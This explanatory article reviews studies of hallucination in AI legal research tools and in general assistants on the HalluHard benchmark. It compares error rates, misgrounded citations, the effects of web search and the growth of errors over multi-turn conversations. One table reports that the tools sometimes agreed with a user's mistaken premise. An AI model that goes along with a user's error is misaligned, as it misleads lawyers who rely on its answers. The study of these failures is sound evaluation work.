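Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis had both advertised retrieval as a remedy for hallucination. In February 2024, a Thomson Reuters executive claimed that retrieval cut hallucinations in Westlaw's tool "to nearly zero", and LexisNexis promised "linked hallucination-free legal citations".

### 202 legal questions

The team wrote or adapted 162 of its 202 questions and copied the other 40 from published sets. The questions fall into four groups:

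- 80 general research questions, including some from preparation for the bar exam, which US lawyers must pass.
- 70 questions on law that differs between courts or has changed. One asks whether, in the federal Sixth Circuit, employers must accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult.
- 22 questions with a false premise. One asks for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise fall on solar panels.
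- 30 questions about simple facts, such as which judge wrote an opinion.

Many legal questions are novel in ways that make retrieval difficult. A court may have overruled the best-known case, or the rule may depend on an unusual combination of place, date and circumstances. Courts may also not have decided the point yet, in which case no database contains a document that settles it.

Magesh and colleagues registered their questions publicly before running them, so they could not later drop the ones that the tools answered well. They made the questions difficult on purpose, and warn that the resulting error rates do not estimate how often the tools fail on lawyers' everyday queries.

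### Incorrect or misgrounded

People with legal training graded every response by hand. They marked a response incorrect if it contained any false information. They labeled a correct response grounded if its main claims cited sources that supported them, misgrounded if the cited sources did not support them or did not apply, and ungrounded if the claims had no citations.

A response counts as a hallucination if it is incorrect or misgrounded. For example, the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. An answer that says so is accurate if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the case that established the right, but is a hallucination if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. Refusals and ungrounded answers count as incomplete.

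To count as "grounded" here, an answer must do more than be faithful to the retrieved text. An accurate description of a case that a higher court has overruled still counts as a hallucination, because the case is no longer good law.

The vendors seem to have used narrower definitions of hallucination. One Thomson Reuters executive apparently meant only invented cases, statutes or regulations. LexisNexis's claim is true only if a citation that links to a real document never counts as a hallucination. Magesh and colleagues point out that, by that standard, a tool could cite the same famous case in reply to every question and never hallucinate.

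### How often each tool was wrong

The fifth column is a rough calculation from the published percentages. It divides hallucinated answers by all answers that were either accurate or hallucinated.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | about 21% | 219 words |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | about 44% | 350 words |
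| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | 17% | about 47% | 175 words |

(The figures for Ask Practical Law AI add up to slightly less than 100%. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, gives "more than 17%" for it and Lexis+ AI in a summary of an earlier draft, and more than 34% for Westlaw.)

GPT-4 without documents hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), a review on the legal research website LLRX. All three tools did better, but the comparison is a little unfair to GPT-4. Its prompt told it to cite cases and not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which probably made it answer questions it would otherwise have declined.

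Ask Practical Law AI is less safe than Lexis+ AI, although their overall hallucination rates are similar. It searches a small collection, so its coverage is low, and it gave incomplete answers to most questions. This low answering rate, g in the earlier identity for wrong answers, kept its errors down. Nearly half of its complete answers were hallucinated. Magesh and colleagues found that when Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI did answer, their responses were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

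Westlaw's answers were also the longest, and a longer answer has more places to go wrong. If an answer makes n statements and each has an independent chance p of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Westlaw's answers were 1.6 times as long as those from Lexis+ AI. If Lexis+ AI's answers contained 1.6 times as many statements, with the same probability p of error in each, its error rate would rise from 21% to about 31% (1 − 0.79^1.6). Westlaw's rate was 44%, so length probably explains less than half of the gap.

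Hallucination rates were slightly higher on questions about particular courts or recent changes, but they were also high on general questions. The tools were most accurate on questions with false premises, which they often corrected. Retrieval could also handle a change in the law. When one question assumed an outdated deadline for a type of lawsuit, Lexis+ AI explained the mistake and cited the statute as amended by Congress.

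Legal answers are hard to grade. When a fourth reader labelled 48 responses as accurate, incomplete or hallucinated without seeing the original labels, the two sets of labels matched 85.4% of the time.

### A real case with the opposite result

One Lexis+ AI response stated that a new Missouri law made unauthorised sleeping and camping on state-owned land a misdemeanour. It cited *Byrd v. State*, a real case that discusses this law, but in *Byrd* the Missouri Supreme Court struck the law down. The response reproduced the court's description of the law and left out the decision.

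A lawyer who clicked on the citation would find the right court discussing the right law, and would have to read further to discover that the answer was wrong. Magesh and colleagues argue that such errors may be more dangerous than invented cases, which a quick search would expose.

Several of the other published errors are similar. In four of ten examples from Westlaw's tool, the answer gives the opposite of what the court decided. In another, the answer presents one party's announcement as a finding by the court. The tool's answers also include the claim that Nebraska's supreme court reversed the US Supreme Court on a matter of federal law, which no state court can do.

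Other errors came from outdated law. Asked about abortion restrictions, Lexis+ AI applied a test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court overruled in 2022. It linked to another case that describes the *Casey* test and had not itself been overturned. Ask Practical Law AI made the same mistake, even though it cited three articles that discuss the overruling, one of them in its title.

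Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without a citation. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the product writes the text first and adds citations afterwards, leaving out cases that its database flags as bad law. If so, readers have no link to check the sentences that are most likely to be false.

The tools display the documents they retrieved, so the team could compare those documents with the answers and look for likely causes of hallucinations. The table shows the share of each tool's hallucinations to which each cause contributed. Some hallucinations had more than one cause.

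| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search missed the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source did not apply (wrong court, wrong statute or overruled) | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Error in reading or reasoning | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreement with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Searching for legal sources can require legal reasoning. One bar exam question asks whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash. The real issue is negligence, but Ask Practical Law AI retrieved articles on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases because the question mentions such a motion.

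For Westlaw's tool, though, the larger problem was misreading. Its search results often seemed relevant, but its answers then misstated them. In the BBC news test, by contrast, only 3.3% of errors came from misreading the correct page. A news story usually states a fact once, but a court opinion may set out both sides' arguments and a lower court's ruling before its own, so a passage on the right point can state a view that the court goes on to reject. In the earlier identity, misreading such passages raises e1, the error rate when the answer is present, and a better retriever would do little to lower it.

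Independent error rates for the current versions of these products are hard to find. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution with the study because it appears to describe older versions. Magesh and colleagues also noticed Lexis+ AI's answers changing during their test. The 17% and 33% rates are therefore weak evidence of what a subscriber would get today, though the kinds of error are still worth checking for.

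### HalluHard's three-turn conversations

Newer results on similar questions come from tests of general-purpose assistants. HalluHard, a benchmark by Fan and colleagues, takes most of its legal questions from Magesh and colleagues' set. It has 950 opening questions, with 200 on coding and 250 on each of three other subjects.

The research questions come from the abstracts of scientific papers published up to 2023. Half of those papers have 5 to 30 citations and half have more than 1,000. The medical questions come from treatment guidelines published before 2023. The coding questions ask for help in Python, R, Scala or Elixir.

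Each test is a conversation. The model answers an opening question and then two follow-ups, which a second language model, playing the user, writes one at a time. Every question comes with an instruction to cite a source beside each factual claim.

For law, research and medicine, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions per subject. Software extracted the claims with citations from each answer and picked five at random, giving up to 1,500 claims per subject for each model. Because the number of claims picked per answer is fixed, a model gains little by writing less.

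The language model GPT-5-mini then checks each claim. It searches the web for the cited source in up to five rounds, opens web pages and PDFs, and receives the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words. A claim counts as a hallucination if the model judges that the source doesn't exist, doesn't match the citation, or doesn't fully support the claim.

In one example, a model cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA and described its questions as covering "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper is real and the citation was correct, but SimpleQA questions must have answers that do not change over time. SAFE, an older checker, uses only the short extracts that a search engine displays, so it can miss evidence deeper in a paper.

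Coding answers rarely cite sources, so the judge looks for installation commands, imports and function calls that refer to things that do not exist. If it finds even one, it marks the whole answer as hallucinated.

### What search changed

The table shows the percentage of claims, or of whole answers for coding, that were hallucinated. Fan and colleagues tested two leading models with and without web search.

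| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |

Search halved the average rate for Opus 4.5 and lowered it by about 16 percentage points for GPT-5.2-thinking. This average combines a per-answer rate for coding with per-claim rates for the other subjects. For law, research and medicine alone, the rate fell from about 71% to 31% for Opus 4.5 and from 61% to 46% for GPT-5.2-thinking.

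The other models had no search, and their averages ranged from 58.8% for GPT-5.2 without reasoning to 85.1% for GPT-5-nano, the smallest OpenAI model tested. Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same family. Google's Gemini models can search too, but the judge could not open the links they returned. All the models date from December 2025 or earlier, and later ones may do better.

Search seems to have made two results slightly worse. GPT-5.2-thinking's rate on legal questions rose by 2.1 points and Opus 4.5's rate on coding rose by 3.3, but both increases could be due to chance. Without search, GPT-5.2's legal rate was 28.8% at low reasoning effort, 33.5% at medium effort (the setting in the table) and 25.7% at high effort, so it varied by more than 2.1 points between settings for no obvious reason. About two-thirds of Opus 4.5's increase on coding came from Elixir, which had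 only 150 answers and is the least familiar of the four languages to many programmers.

It is more surprising that search did not visibly help GPT-5.2-thinking on law, since it halved the same model's coding errors. The model may have already known many of the leading cases, because its error rate on law without search was less than half its rate on research. Its remaining errors may have been mostly misreadings, like those from Westlaw's tool, which finding more cases would not fix. Fan and colleagues do not test this explanation.

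### Wrong citations and unsupported claims

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues report the two kinds of failure separately. The last column is calculated from their figures by subtracting the claims with a wrong citation from all hallucinated claims.

| Model | Wrong citation | Claim not supported | Either failure | Right citation, claim not supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 83.9% | 84.0% | 45.4% |
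| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 29.6% | 22.6% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | 28.1% | 73.8% | 75.3% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 52.6% | 46.2% |

Search removed most of the invented or garbled citations from both models, as one would expect, because a model can copy the title and authors from a web page. It did much less to ensure that the cited sources supported GPT-5.2-thinking's claims. With or without search, the model cited a real paper that did not support the claim for nearly half of its claims. For Opus 4.5, search halved the share of claims with this problem.

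The result for GPT-5.2-thinking is a little better among claims with a correct citation, because search gave it many more of those. The unsupported share of these claims fell from about 66% to 49% for GPT-5.2-thinking, and from 74% to 24% for Opus 4.5.

Part of the problem is that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, and the models could not open a PDF from a link in the search results. A model can then cite a paper after seeing little more than its title and abstract, and fill in the details from memory. Fan and colleagues also observed that Claude cited more encyclopaedia-style pages while GPT more often cited research papers, which probably explains some of the gap between them. Opus 4.5's rate may therefore be lower partly because it chose sources it could read. Those sources suit most readers, though a scientist might still want the original paper.

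A company that checks only whether links work would catch few of these errors. If the broadband company's assistant recommended the prepaid bag to the customer abroad and cited the ordinary returns page, the link would open and the page would mention the bag.

### Errors over the conversation

Hallucination rates on questions about law, research and medicine rose from the first answer in a conversation to the third. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the model reading its own earlier answers, which remain in its input. If it invents a source in the first answer, it can treat that source as established fact in the second.

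In the research conversations, the models repeated some of the wrong references from their first answers in later answers. Without search or extended reasoning, GPT-5.2 repeated 34 of 166, or 20%. GPT-5.2-thinking repeated 12.5%, and Opus 4.5 repeated 4%.

For most models, those counts look too low for repeated references to explain the whole increase. A false statement can mislead later answers without its citation appearing again, so earlier errors could explain more of the increase than repeated references do. The follow-up questions may also be harder. In the legal conversations, the model playing the user was told to ask something specific about precedents, cases or principles, and specific questions tend to depend on rarer facts. Asking a model the same follow-ups in a fresh conversation would help separate the effect of earlier errors from that of harder questions.

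In coding conversations, the rate fell as the conversation went on. These conversations usually began with a request to build something and then narrowed to one function or bug, which left less room for invention.

### Whether the comparison favours search

Citing sources as instructed is hard for a model that cannot look anything up, because it has to reproduce case names, volume numbers and page numbers from memory. The judge is told to give no partial credit for legal claims, so a true statement with the wrong page number counts as a hallucination. Opus 4.5's 60% hallucination rate without search therefore does not mean that 60% of what it wrote was false, and some of the improvement with search comes from copying references correctly.

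The benefit of search would probably be larger on newer papers, however. The papers and guidelines used here were all public by 2023, before the developers' stated training cutoffs for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, so the models could have learned them.

The judge also makes mistakes. Two postgraduates spent about 10 hours checking just over 120 claims from 10 research answers. The judge agreed with their final labels on 97.0% of citations and 87.9% of content decisions, while SAFE agreed on 81.8% of content decisions. The postgraduates agreed with each other on 92.5% of content decisions, so some of the disputed claims were hard for people too.

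If the judge disagreed with people on 12% of claims everywhere, and always in the same direction, Opus 4.5's true rate of unsupported content could be as low as 17% or as high as 42%, rather than the measured 29.5%. Most of the 54-point improvement with search would still remain. Small differences are less reliable, especially in law and medicine, where the judge was not checked against people.

### Two rates of 33%

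On HalluHard's legal questions, 33.0% of the claims sampled from Opus 4.5 with search were hallucinations. In the study by Magesh and colleagues, 33% of the answers from Westlaw's tool contained a hallucination. The two rates are not directly comparable because the first is a share of claims and the second is a share of answers.

If each answer had five such claims and the errors were independent, about 86% of Opus 4.5's answers (1 − 0.67^5) would contain at least one error. Errors probably cluster in particular answers, which would lower that figure. Either way, we can't conclude that Opus 4.5 is less reliable than Westlaw's tool was in 2024, because the two studies used different graders and shared only some of their questions, and HalluHard includes follow-ups.

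Rates from short-answer tests, such as GPT-5-thinking's error rate of at most 4.9% on SimpleQA with search, are even less comparable. SimpleQA does not require a source, so an answer can be right even if the page behind it is wrong. It also includes abstentions in the total when calculating the error rate, which lowers the rate for a cautious model. HalluHard's software skips expressions of doubt and claims without a citation, so a model gets no credit for admitting that it cannot find a case.

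A reader can use the failure rate per claim to estimate how much checking a long answer will need. At 30%, about three of an answer's ten citations would fail. A lawyer who plans to file the whole answer in court needs the failure rate per answer, because one bad citation may cause trouble.
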